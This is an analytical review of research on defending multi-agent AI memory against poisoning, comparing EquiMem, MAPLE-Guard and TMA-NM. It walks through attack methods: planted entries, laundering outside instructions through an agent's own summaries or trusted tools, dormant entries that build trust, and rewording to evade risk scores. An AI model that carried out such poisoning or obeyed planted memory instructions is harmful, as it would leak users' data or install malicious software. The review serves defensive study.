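EquiMem measures how consistent an entry is with the existing memory, so a false entry can be perfectly consistent if the memory contains nothing on its subject. Meng and colleagues acknowledge this problem for a nearly empty memory. In their example, the first note about the release dates of two films gets the maximum score of 1.0, and would have got the same score if the dates had been wrong. They expect the problem to fade as the memory fills up, but even a large memory lacks entries on some subjects. If no agent has yet needed a package for a particular job, a note recommending a malicious one may have few neighbours and leave current search results unchanged. It would then enter with a high weight and be in the memory when an agent first needs such a package.

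Conversely, a true correction can look disruptive. If the false note about *E.T.* had entered the memory first, a note naming Spielberg would have displaced it in the same search and looked just as disruptive. WikiTrust similarly favoured established text, but its editors could replace a mistake directly. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) also found that changing only the order in which an agent consolidated the same genuine experiences could lead it to behave badly later.

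Meng and colleagues argue that useful entries shift results across auditors' searches, while manipulative ones take over the results in one region. But the alignment formula measures only how much the results change, so it can't distinguish a correction from an attack that changes the results by the same amount. Meng and colleagues also say the system can adjust an entry's weight as evidence accumulates. This could eventually help a correction, but the correction may first have to pass the threshold to become part of that evidence.

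Meng and colleagues also report a failure that occurs when agents share a mistaken belief. In a conversation about someone who had moved to Boston, four of five auditors searched for that person's job in New York, probably because their shared model associated new jobs with New York. A false note placing the job in New York matched these searches and passed with a score of 0.70. They suggest using different models for different agents, which should help if the models don't make the same mistakes.

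These examples also show the limits of the paper's game-theoretic guarantee. The proof defines an entry's detectability as one minus its EquiMem score, and derives its measure of how well the entry agrees with the memory from the same score. It therefore shows that agents have an incentive to propose high-scoring entries, which is useful only to the extent that those entries are true. The method doesn't assume that any particular agent is honest, but Meng and colleagues acknowledge that it is designed to detect manipulation by a minority. It also requires everyone to trust the program that calculates the scores.

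Another approach keeps contradictory entries and shows them together. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a memory that gave debating agents only the highest-ranked fact. Showing the agents the ranked set of conflicting facts reduced successful attacks from 22 to 7 out of 122 poisoned items, at no extra cost. It also raised the F1 score, which measures answer accuracy on a scale of 0 to 1, by 0.34.

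This could let the correction about *E.T.* reach the agents along with the note it contradicts. It helps less with the first note on an unfamiliar package, because there is no conflicting entry to show.

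## MAPLE-Guard: checking entries when they are written, shared and read

EquiMem does most of its checking before an entry enters memory, so a false note on a new subject can pass and then spread. *MAPLE-Guard*, by Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, describes a system that also checks entries later, when an agent retrieves them or the system shares them more widely. The system adjusts each entry's scores based on the outcomes of the tasks that used it.

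### Four checkpoints

In some teams, every agent writes directly to a common pool. According to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), other teams combine private stores with a shared one and use a policy to decide where new information goes. One such system, Collaborative Memory, shares generally useful information and keeps information about a particular user private.

MAPLE-Guard adds a check when an entry moves from a private store to the shared one, a step called promotion. A false note in a private store misleads one agent, but after promotion it can mislead the whole team. MAPLE-Guard also checks entries when an agent writes or retrieves them, and when they are about to reach an agent other than their author.

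| Checkpoint | Main reasons for stopping an entry | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | It contains a password, has a risk of at least 0.50 and a suspicious origin or history, or reads like an instruction | The system rejects it, quarantines it, or stores it with a warning, respectively |
| Retrieval | Its risk is at least 0.48, or its content seems dangerous and its trust is low | It stays out of the prompt |
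| Promotion | Its risk is at least 0.34, its trust is below 0.62, or it came from outside | The system quarantines it |
| Reuse by another agent | It is in quarantine, or the agent lacks permission to read it | The agent doesn't receive it |

Promotion has the strictest risk limit. An agent can keep using a private entry with a risk of 0.40, but the entry is quarantined if the system tries to promote it. The last checkpoint mainly enforces earlier decisions and has no risk limit of its own. The first checkpoint's warning is placed in front of the text, so an agent can still read any harmful instruction in the entry.

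### The risk score

The risk score combines eight signals, each between 0 and 1:

| Signal | What raises it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | An outside or unverified source | 0.24 |
| History | Records of handoffs between agents, promotions or observations from tools | 0.20 |
| Claims of success | Words such as "validated" or "high-confidence" | 0.14 |
| Instructions | Wording that tells the reader to reuse or prioritise the entry | 0.14 |
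| Answer binding | Phrases such as "choose option B" | 0.12 |
| Triggers | Phrases typical of attacks that wait for a particular question | 0.10 |
| Clustering | More than half of the retrieved answers being the same | 0.04 |
| Agent's reputation | A poor record for the agent that wrote the entry | 0.02 |

Provenance and history together carry 0.44 of the weight, so an entry's origin can raise its risk even if its wording seems harmless. For example, an entry that came directly from an external source gets 0.85 for provenance, which adds 0.20 to its risk. An entry derived from an untrusted one also inherits part of that entry's risk, but only if the system still has a record of the connection. TMA-NM addresses this condition more directly.

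The system calculates the score with fixed rules and no language model, which makes it cheap. But the rules depend heavily on wording. Suppose that the compromised agent in the package example writes "Package B worked well for this job." If the note's source is unverified, it gets 0.24 for provenance, and the agent's reputation of 0.2 gives 0.8 for the last signal. With the other signals at zero, the note's risk is

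0.24 × 0.24 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.07,

far below every limit. SENTINEL, the defence against FARMA, had a similar weakness when attackers reworded their entries. Xiong and colleagues assumed that attackers generally didn't know about the guard and couldn't falsify its records, and they don't claim that their hand-chosen weights are the best ones.

### Trust and ranking

After each task, the system updates the scores of every entry that the agents used. Success raises an entry's trust by 0.03, and failure lowers it by 0.05. The system also keeps a utility score, which is a running average of outcomes:

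new utility = 0.8 × old utility + 0.2 × outcome,

where the outcome is 1 for success and −1 for failure. It can later recalculate trust from the entry's provenance and record, so these changes aren't always final.

At retrieval, the system ranks entries by

similarity + 0.8 × utility + 0.5 × trust − 1.15 × risk − other penalties.

The other penalties cover dangerous content, doubtful sources and readers without permission. Suppose that these and the utility scores are all zero. A poisoned entry with a similarity of 0.80, a trust of 0.4 and a risk of 0.4 scores

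0.80 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 1.15 × 0.4 = 0.54.

An honest entry with a similarity of 0.65, a trust of 0.8 and a risk of 0.1 scores about 0.94, so it ranks first even though the poisoned entry matches the question more closely. The full formula would widen its lead slightly because the penalty for dangerous content also includes part of the risk score.

### Tests with three hostile agents out of eight

Xiong and colleagues tested teams of eight agents, three of them hostile, over three rounds of discussion. They paired five benchmarks with five attacks and used two models, Qwen3.5-122B and Gemma 4 31B.

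The paper reports two measures. A task counts as successful if at least half of the honest agents give a correct final answer (two of the benchmarks require more than half). An honest agent's output counts as damaged if the agent retrieved a poisoned entry and then got the task wrong. The percentages of successful tasks and damaged outputs needn't add up to 100. For example, if three of five honest agents are right and the other two are wrong after retrieving poisoned entries, the task is successful but 40% of its outputs are damaged. Neither measure shows whether the attacker got the particular answer or action it wanted, so the share of damaged outputs isn't an attack success rate in the usual sense.

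The table gives the results with Gemma, with the percentage of successful tasks first and the percentage of damaged outputs second. PIGuard is a trained detector that looks for planted instructions in retrieved entries.

| Benchmark | No defence | PIGuard | MAPLE-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 22.0 / 75.1 | 14.7 / 55.6 | 56.2 / 5.8 |
| LongMemEval (long user histories) | 38.2 / 67.8 | 55.4 / 4.1 | 42.3 / 0.7 |
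| AppWorld (actions in simulated apps) | 24.1 / 68.8 | 24.8 / 0.3 | 95.3 / 0.0 |
| CSQA (common-sense questions) | 75.1 / 28.7 | 78.5 / 22.5 | 78.7 / 21.8 |
| InjectAgent (tool use) | 14.8 / 84.4 | 60.5 / 32.3 | 33.3 / 56.1 |

MAPLE-Guard did much better than PIGuard on MMLU and AppWorld, but PIGuard was clearly better on InjectAgent, where the attack came through a tool. On LongMemEval, more tasks succeeded with PIGuard than with MAPLE-Guard for both models. Using both together raised the success rate on LongMemEval to 69.6% with Gemma, higher than either achieved alone.

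The AppWorld results show why both measures are needed. PIGuard almost eliminated damaged outputs, yet the team still failed three-quarters of its tasks. Most of those failures must have had another cause, perhaps that the filter also removed useful entries.

With Qwen, MAPLE-Guard had the highest success rate on four of the five benchmarks, but some of its leads were tiny (99.8% against PIGuard's 99.4% on AppWorld). It also had access to provenance records that the other defences lacked. On CSQA, the software set some starting scores using knowledge of which agents were attackers, which a real system wouldn't have.

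When nobody was attacking, the checks lowered success by at most 1.5 points and raised it by as much as 7 points across the ten combinations of model and benchmark.

### Checking early or only at retrieval

In a fairer comparison, two versions of the system had the same records, risk score and feedback, but one used all four checkpoints and the other only filtered entries at retrieval. With Gemma on AppWorld, the full version succeeded on 88.4% of tasks, and 0.1% of its outputs were damaged. The retrieval-only version succeeded on 65.0% of tasks, and 21.6% of its outputs were damaged.

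This is good evidence that the extra checks help, although the size of the benefit is uncertain. They raised success from 41.8% to 82.5% when the agents communicated in a chain, but only from 79.5% to 86.8% in a tree-shaped network. The test used one random seed. The promotion check is also stricter than the retrieval check, so part of the benefit may come from stricter limits rather than earlier checks. A retrieval filter with a risk limit of 0.34 might have closed some of the gap.

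In a separate test on LongMemEval, Xiong and colleagues removed one checkpoint at a time. Removing the promotion check did the most harm, lowering success from 73.6% to 60.0% and raising damaged outputs from 0.9% to 14.5%. Removing any of the other three lowered success by less.

### Dependence on correct answers

These results relied on feedback based on the benchmarks' correct answers. On AppWorld, a new entry from a successful task started with a trust of 0.78 and a utility of 0.65. An entry from a failed task started at 0.42 and −0.25, so its trust was too low for promotion. The difference is worth 0.90 points in the ranking formula, so an entry from a failed task would rarely outrank one from a successful task, even if it matched the question more closely.

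Without feedback from correct answers, success on AppWorld fell from 88.4% to 67.7%, and damaged outputs rose from 0.1% to 16.3%. New honest entries in this version started with a trust of 0.5, also below the limit for promotion, so success may have fallen partly because the system could no longer share useful entries. Freezing only the utility scores had a similar effect, with 68.1% success and 17.4% damaged outputs.

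A company whose agents work on tasks without an answer key would have to rely on tests or a language-model judge, and the system would inherit their mistakes.

### Larger teams

The benefit was small in larger teams. MAPLE-Guard reduced the share of damaged outputs in the final round from 26.5% to 23.2% with 30 agents, and from 24.3% to 21.8% with 50. Even with the guard, the share in 30-agent teams rose from 20.0% in the first round to 23.2% in the third, although it rose faster without the guard.

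The share of hostile agents stayed the same, so larger teams had more attackers and more possible interactions. The tests can't separate these effects, but they suggest that a company with a team of 50 agents shouldn't expect the near-zero damage seen in some of the eight-agent tests.

### Crediting every entry that was used

When a task succeeds, MAPLE-Guard raises the score of every entry the agents used, whether or not it helped. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a rough way to assign credit. An attacker can exploit this with an entry that is harmless on most tasks and misleading on one. The planted transcripts in Ahn and Chang's experiments were of this kind.

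In the ranking example, suppose agents use the poisoned entry in three successful tasks and don't use the honest one. The poisoned entry's trust and utility both rise to 0.49, and its score rises from 0.54 to 0.98, ahead of the honest entry's 0.94. An entry that has no effect on results gains trust on average whenever the team succeeds on more than 62.5% of tasks, the rate at which gains of 0.03 and losses of 0.05 cancel out. A dormant poisoned entry therefore gains trust more easily in a team that succeeds more often.

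Scores based on outcomes can still be useful predictors. MAPLE-Guard's utility score builds on the method in *MemRL* (2026), where success rates rose from 21.5% for the entries with the lowest scores to 88.1% for those with the highest. But an entry may score well because of the other entries retrieved with it.

In *When to Forget*, Simsek (2026) simulated a useful entry and a nearly useless one that agents always retrieved together. Their true usefulness was 0.90 and 0.05, yet after 10,000 tasks both scored about 0.49. The scores began to separate clearly only when the useful entry appeared without the other in about 30% of tasks. Simsek found the same problem with real text, where a note on reversing a Python list and a less relevant note on Python lists both scored 0.77. Useful entries also got low scores when agents retrieved them only for hard tasks, because those tasks usually failed.

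Collecting more outcomes doesn't solve this. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, show that if an entry's score is the average outcome of the tasks that used it, the expected squared error in measuring its own contribution is

bias² + variance ÷ number of uses.

Using an entry more often shrinks only the second term. The bias remains because it comes from how often the tasks would have succeeded anyway and from the other entries retrieved alongside it. In one test, 10% of the initial entries were noise. Encouraging the system to try less-used entries nearly doubled the average number of times this noise gained credit, from 3.7 to 7.2. Yang and colleagues reduced this number to 2.4 by keeping at most four entries for each task, but their system still relies on the outcome of the whole task.

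*Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) identifies a further problem. When every task retrieves the same number of entries, the rewards may show that one entry is better than another, but not whether either is better than no entry at all. Suppose each task retrieves exactly three entries, and its expected reward is a baseline plus each entry's contribution. Adding 0.1 to every entry's contribution and subtracting 0.3 from the baseline leaves every task's predicted reward unchanged.

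A more direct method is to run a task with and without an entry and compare the results, as in *MemCredit* (2026). Removing one entry at a time can be misleading, because if two entries contain the same necessary fact, removing either one changes nothing. An attacker could exploit this by planting two versions of a false note. *MemCredit* therefore also tests entries alone and in smaller groups, though each comparison requires extra runs.

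*MemAudit* (2026) combines causal tests with a search for entries that don't fit the rest of the memory. In tests on question answering, it stopped the attack completely when poisoned entries made up 10% or 15% of the memory. At 25%, the attack still succeeded in 40% to 70% of cases, depending on the model.

Credit could also extend to an entry's sources. *MemQ* (2026) describes a method that passes credit from the entries an agent used back to the older entries that helped create them. If agents had copied a false claim into new notes, later failures when agents use those notes could lower the original entry's score, but successes would raise it.

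Even perfectly assigned credit would measure whether an entry is useful, not whether it is true or safe. Dao, Kathalkar and Eaton (2026) acknowledge in *Weighted Memory Tree* that misleading information can keep a high score if it contributes to actions that appear successful. Comparing results with and without a note would still reward one that recommends the password-stealing package, because the package passes its tests.

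### The small role of an agent's reputation

MAPLE-Guard's results provide very little evidence on whether weighting entries by their authors' reputations works, because the difference between the best and worst possible reputation changes an entry's risk by only 0.02 and its ranking score by about 0.03. In the package example, the honest agents have a reputation of 0.9 and the compromised agent has 0.2, which would change the gap between their notes' ranking scores by only about 0.02. The note for package B would still rank first if it were closer to the question by 0.05 and the notes were equal apart from that and reputation.

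When the system recalculates an entry's trust, an agent's reputation can also affect the result, but Xiong and colleagues didn't measure this effect separately. None of their tests removed the reputation signal alone or gave it a larger weight. The version without feedback from correct answers stopped updating reputations, but it also changed how entries gained trust and qualified for promotion.

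The software wasn't designed to keep long records of agents either. Reputations start at 0.5, rise by 0.015 after a success and fall by 0.020 after a failure, but they return to 0.5 when the system reloads its memory. The software also treats a reputation of exactly zero as missing and replaces it with 0.5, so an agent that had lost all its reputation could return to the starting value.

The low weight limits what a sleeper can gain from a good record, since an entry from an agent with a perfect reputation has a risk only 0.01 lower than the same entry from an unknown agent. The attacker would do better to build up the trust and utility of a particular entry. But the low weight also means that an agent's long record of bad advice barely raises the risk assigned to a new, plausibly worded note it writes.

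## TMA-NM: tying permission to act to an entry's origin

MAPLE-Guard passes on some of an untrusted entry's risk to entries derived from it, but only while the system has a record of the connection. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) shows how attackers can break that connection and argues that scoring entries by how they look cannot make them safe to act on. Louck's alternative, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), records where each entry came from and uses that record to decide what an agent may do with the entry.

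### Three ways to launder an entry

The first way uses the agent's own summary. In Louck's example, an agent doing research reads a web page that says to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves this in its own words. Weeks later a user asks about backups, and the agent finds what looks like its own note and sends the list.

The second uses a trusted tool. A company's search tool may work correctly and still return a document that an outsider wrote. If the system trusts everything the tool returns, it also trusts the outsider's text.

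The third uses several planted items that seem to agree, like the coordinated entries that MemShield looks for. An agent may treat their agreement as confirmation, although no trusted source has checked the claim.

Laundering by summary can be very common. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, had language models condense outside content into memory without asking them to keep track of sources. In one set of tests, 99.0% of the summaries presented outside content as something like the user's own history or an established procedure. Only 8.3% of the attacks led to the attacker's action in the next task, so memory can be full of laundered entries even when few attacks succeed.

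Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, simulated attacks on a memory that weights claims by their source. Four trusted reports supported a true fact, and an attacker added up to 50 false reports from a low-trust source. The attack never succeeded when the false reports came directly from that source, but it always succeeded when they came through a trusted tool. It failed again when the tool's output inherited the source's low trust. Singh gave every source the correct trust level and didn't build the tracking that inheritance would need, so the simulation tests the rule but not whether a system could label entries correctly.

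### The misattribution gap

A shared store makes laundering easier if it keeps an entry's text without its source. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied this with three agents that retrieved company policies, summarised them and wrote reports. The agents shared a database of 90 genuine documents. An attacker added a document worded as ordinary policy, which led the agents to include prohibited customer or patient identifiers in their reports.

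The database had no source labels, so the agents treated the false policy like the genuine ones. Their reports also went back into the database, where they could reinforce the false policy. In longer tests with 14 of the more effective documents, 64% of document-model combinations reached a 100% violation rate within five sessions. A filter trained to detect memory poisoning found nothing in 508 checks.

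Ahad and colleagues then used three methods to look for the cause of the agent's failure in 64 of these cases. One method attributed every failure to the model, one identified the correct cause half the time, and one always gave an ambiguous result. A company that relied on the first method would retrain its model and leave the document in place, so the violations would return. Ahad and colleagues call this the misattribution gap.

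The paper also proves that an audit of the model and its session logs can't distinguish a poisoned memory from a misaligned model. The proof doesn't cover audits that change the memory. One such audit removed the retrieved entries one at a time and reran the task. It identified the false policy in 21 of the 24 attacks where the test was informative, with no false alarms in 14 harmless cases.

The gap matters for reputation because the agents in these tests were honest. If a reputation system used a method that blamed the model, it would lower the scores of the agents that followed the policy but not the score of the policy's author.

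A system that tracks sources can still lose them between sessions. Ahad and colleagues tested an existing defence called FIDES, which labels untrusted content during a session. When that content was stored in the database and retrieved in a later session, the label was missing in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101. Their own defence stores the label with the document and, before agents read an outside document, removes any instructions about which fields to include. It blocked 107 of the 110 attacks.

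But if an agent summarised an outside document, the summary received an internal label, so Louck's first laundering method would still work. Later checks can't easily repair this. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that inspecting an entry's wording can't recover a source that the system has already discarded.

### Recording origin and passing on distrust

In TMA-NM, a monitoring program labels each entry when it arrives, based on the channel it came through, such as a web page or an authenticated tool. The agent can't change the label.

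| Origin | What the entry can do by itself |
|---|---|
| Outside content, including other users' messages | It can't authorise a consequential action |
| The agent's own notes | It can inform the agent |
| The user or a trusted tool | It can support an action |

Anything derived from outside content keeps the outside label, however harmless the new wording looks. If any input to a trusted tool is untrusted, the tool's whole output also gets this label. The monitor can't trace data inside the tool, so it can't label only the parts that outside content affected.

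Before a consequential action, such as a payment or a change of settings, the monitor checks the most important detail, for example the recipient's account. If that detail came from an untrusted entry, the action can go ahead only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the detail or the user approves the action. The approval works once and covers only the exact tool, recipient and amount, so an attacker can't get approval for one payment and then change the recipient. TMA-NM also keeps a tamper-evident log of its decisions, which helps investigators but doesn't block attacks.

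Suppose the note recommending package B came from a web page. An agent could read it, but couldn't install B unless, for example, the company's list of approved packages and a separate security service both confirmed it. Four more notes from new identities wouldn't help the attacker, and neither would a long record of good contributions. The rule would also block package A if the only evidence for A came from the web.

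The untrusted label can spread quickly under this rule. If 10% of entries are untrusted and an agent summarises ten chosen at random, the summary has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of being labelled untrusted. Xu and colleagues reduce this problem in a similar system, PPMF, by tracking the sources of each claim used in an action instead of labelling the whole summary. In their tests, PPMF blocked every unauthorised high-risk action when the records were correct. When they forged 10% of the user confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they gave 10% of actions too low a risk label, 11.2% succeeded.

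Distrusting a source also means losing what it gets right. When Singh sent true corrections through a low-trust source, the memory's accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average. Part of the reason may be the update rule. For a fact with two possible values, a report with trust r multiplies the odds of the reported value by

r / (1 − r).

At r = 0.2, each report cuts the odds to a quarter, so the report counts as evidence against what it claims. This defeats a flood of false reports, but an attacker could exploit it by repeating the truth. Four reports of a true fact at r = 0.9 raise even odds to 6,561 to 1, but seven more at r = 0.2 would lower them to about 0.4 to 1, and the memory would favour the false value. Setting a minimum of r = 0.5 would prevent this, because a distrusted report would then have no effect. TMA-NM avoids the problem because it doesn't count untrusted entries as evidence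 for or against an action.

### The three theorems

Louck calls a defence malleable if laundering can raise an entry's authority without the agreement of a trusted source or the user. The theorems concern a safety condition under which an entry of untrusted origin may authorise a consequential action only with two independent trusted confirmations or fresh user approval.

1. A defence that judges entries by their content, or by a derivation record that laundering can alter, is malleable and can violate the condition.
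2. If the system doesn't record origin when an entry is written, a violation is possible.
3. A defence that ties authority to origin, and raises it only through those confirmations or that approval, is not malleable and always meets the condition.

Louck checked the theorems with TLC, a program that examines every state a model of a system can reach. The model had three memory slots, at most two sessions and a threshold of two confirmations. For the first theorem, TLC found a three-step violation: the attacker's content enters memory, the agent paraphrases it, and the agent acts on it. For the third theorem, it found no violation in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

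Louck also used TLC to check that no single step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, even from safe states that the model would never reach. This suggests that the third theorem holds for memories of any size, but Louck argued the extension to any size by hand.

The third theorem is less surprising than it may sound, because the rule that permits an action is the same as the safety condition. The check is still useful because it shows that paraphrasing or adding entries can't get around the rule. But it assumes that every origin label is correct, and labelling origins correctly is the hard part in practice.

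The first theorem is too broad as worded, because a defence that refuses every action is immune to laundering. The practical claim that judging content or derivation can't make a memory both safe and useful needs experiments to support it.

### Results with eight language models

Louck tested five approaches with eight models from six developers, in settings such as payroll, procurement and healthcare. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's payment, purchase, change of settings or transfer of data. The table gives percentages.

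| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Trust scoring | 0 | 68 | 100 |
| Tracking derivation | 0 | 47 | 100 |
| Tracking permissions within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Trust scoring stopped every direct attack, but against laundered attacks it did no better than having no defence. Tracking derivation resisted planted items that seemed to agree, but attacks through summaries and trusted tools got past it, partly because it treated entries of unclear origin as trusted. In a smaller test with three models, a stricter version that refused such entries cut the success rate of attacks through summaries from 78% to 0%. Attacks through trusted tools still succeeded 74% of the time, and the stricter version refused every legitimate action whose origin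 was unclear.

TMA-NM stopped all 576 laundered attacks. It also blocked four published memory attacks that Louck reproduced, which succeeded in 38.2% of runs without a defence. With the memory software Mem0, which rewrites entries as it stores them, attacks succeeded in half of the runs without a defence and in none of the runs with TMA-NM.

The 100% figure for legitimate actions covers only those with enough trusted confirmations. When a legitimate action relied on outside information and lacked those confirmations, TMA-NM always asked the user. Louck didn't measure how often everyday tasks would have two independent confirmations. If few do, users will get many approval requests and may start accepting them without reading them.

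### How far this counts against reputation

We can learn little about reputation from the 68% figure, because the trust-scoring defence didn't use any contributor's past record. It approved an action if any supporting entry looked harmless, as laundered entries are designed to, or if at least two entries made the same claim. Louck describes this rule as similar to SuperLocalMemory's, but SuperLocalMemory scores agents by their behaviour.

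The figure may also understate how well content scoring can work. In a separate test with three models, Louck had a language model judge how malicious each entry seemed. At one threshold, the judge allowed every legitimate action and 25.9% of the laundered attacks, compared with 55.6% of the attacks at the most lenient threshold. The only threshold that stopped every attack also blocked every legitimate action, which supports Louck's main point. But the judge is still more useful than the fixed rule in the main benchmark.

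A reputation system could still fail in the same way if it credits a summary to the agent that wrote it. In the package example, the weight of the recommendation for package B would rise from 0.2 to 0.9 once an honest agent summarised it. If the summary instead inherits the lowest weight among its sources, its weight stays at 0.2. Laundering is a strong argument against giving an entry the reputation of whoever wrote it last, but it doesn't rule out scoring the original contributors.

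Louck's tests also left out attacks between agents that share a memory. If a compromised agent wrote a false note without using any outside content, the monitor would label the note as coming from an agent. According to the table of origins, such a note can inform an agent but not authorize an action. But Louck's published procedure for approving actions blocks only details that came from untrusted entries, so it might let another agent act on the note. A shared memory would need a clearer rule, such as treating other agents' notes as untrusted until someone confirms them.

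TMA-NM doesn't block misleading answers either, and Louck reports that these remained common with every defence. It probably wouldn't have prevented the violations in Ahad and colleagues' tests, where the harm was in the text of a report. It also offers no way to choose between two agents' conflicting notes when both have the same kind of origin. Reputation could help with both problems, because a reader could use it to judge which note is more likely to be right.

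TMA-NM relies on correct origin labels, which many memory systems lack. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) says that memory provenance "remains underdeveloped" and that tracking it becomes more complex when several agents pass claims to one another. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, any false information it returns will carry a trusted label. Louck therefore requires two confirmations for details from untrusted entries, but a false detail directly from the compromised tool wouldn't need any.

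### What counts as an independent confirmation

Louck counts two sources as independent if they have separate identities and administrators and don't draw on the same data. In a test with three models, no attack succeeded with only one compromised source. With two compromised sources under different administrators, 67% of attacks succeeded. When the two shared an administrator, the success rate was the same if the monitor counted them separately, but zero if it counted them as one. Requiring three confirmations stopped all attacks that used two compromised sources.

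Language models used as confirmers often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies and have separate identities and administrators. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies, so better models may not be more independent.

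Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much independent evidence a panel of models provides. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges from seven model families had an average correlation of 0.391 on one test, so together they count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. By the same formula, two judges count as about 1.4 votes, and adding more judges can never raise the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of the questions, which would almost never happen with independent judges. The questions were about the meaning of short texts, on which people often disagree, so the correlation might be lower for clearer facts.

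Weighting the judges by accuracy hardly helped. Even methods that used the correct answers closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. Weighting by reputation has a similar problem, because if every well-regarded agent believes the same false claim, changing their weights won't reveal it.

Similar results appear in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

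Using different model families may help less than using more accurate models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both accept one is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each approve 10% of malicious packages. If their errors were independent, both would approve 1% of them. With a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for models' written answers, both would approve 3.25%. Lowering the correlation to 0.15 would reduce this to 2.35%, but halving each model's error rate instead would reduce it to 1.4%.

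Their measurements are consistent with this. In tests that read models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

These were ordinary mistakes, but an attacker could test a false claim on several models and plant only a version that fools them all. A signed record from the package's publisher and a test on an isolated computer would be more independent of each other than two models' opinions, because they are different kinds of evidence.

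A human reviewer may also add more than another model would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

### Telling the agent where an entry came from

A simpler measure is to put a source label in the prompt and let the agent decide how much to trust the entry. The software company Arcade.dev tested a warning that the stored text was written by another agent and might be out of date. Argha reports in *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default* that such warnings reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. Argha's summary of the talk doesn't give the number of trials or define the contamination, so it is hard to know how widely the result applies. Argha also acknowledges that some kinds of attack remain unsolved.

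The Agentic AI Foundation's *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* calls the result "a large improvement and a terrible security boundary". That seems right. If each poisoned entry had an independent 33.3% chance of working, an attacker who planted three would have a 70% chance of at least one success.

Xu and colleagues had less success with source notes that a language model wrote into the memory text. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time with these notes and 86.7% without them. They also asked a model whether a memory's source justified an action. A strict version refused every legitimate action, and a permissive one let through 98.4% of attacks.

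Source labels are therefore a poor substitute for a check outside the model when an agent is about to make a payment or install a package. They may be more useful when an agent is only answering a question, because TMA-NM lets it use untrusted entries for that.
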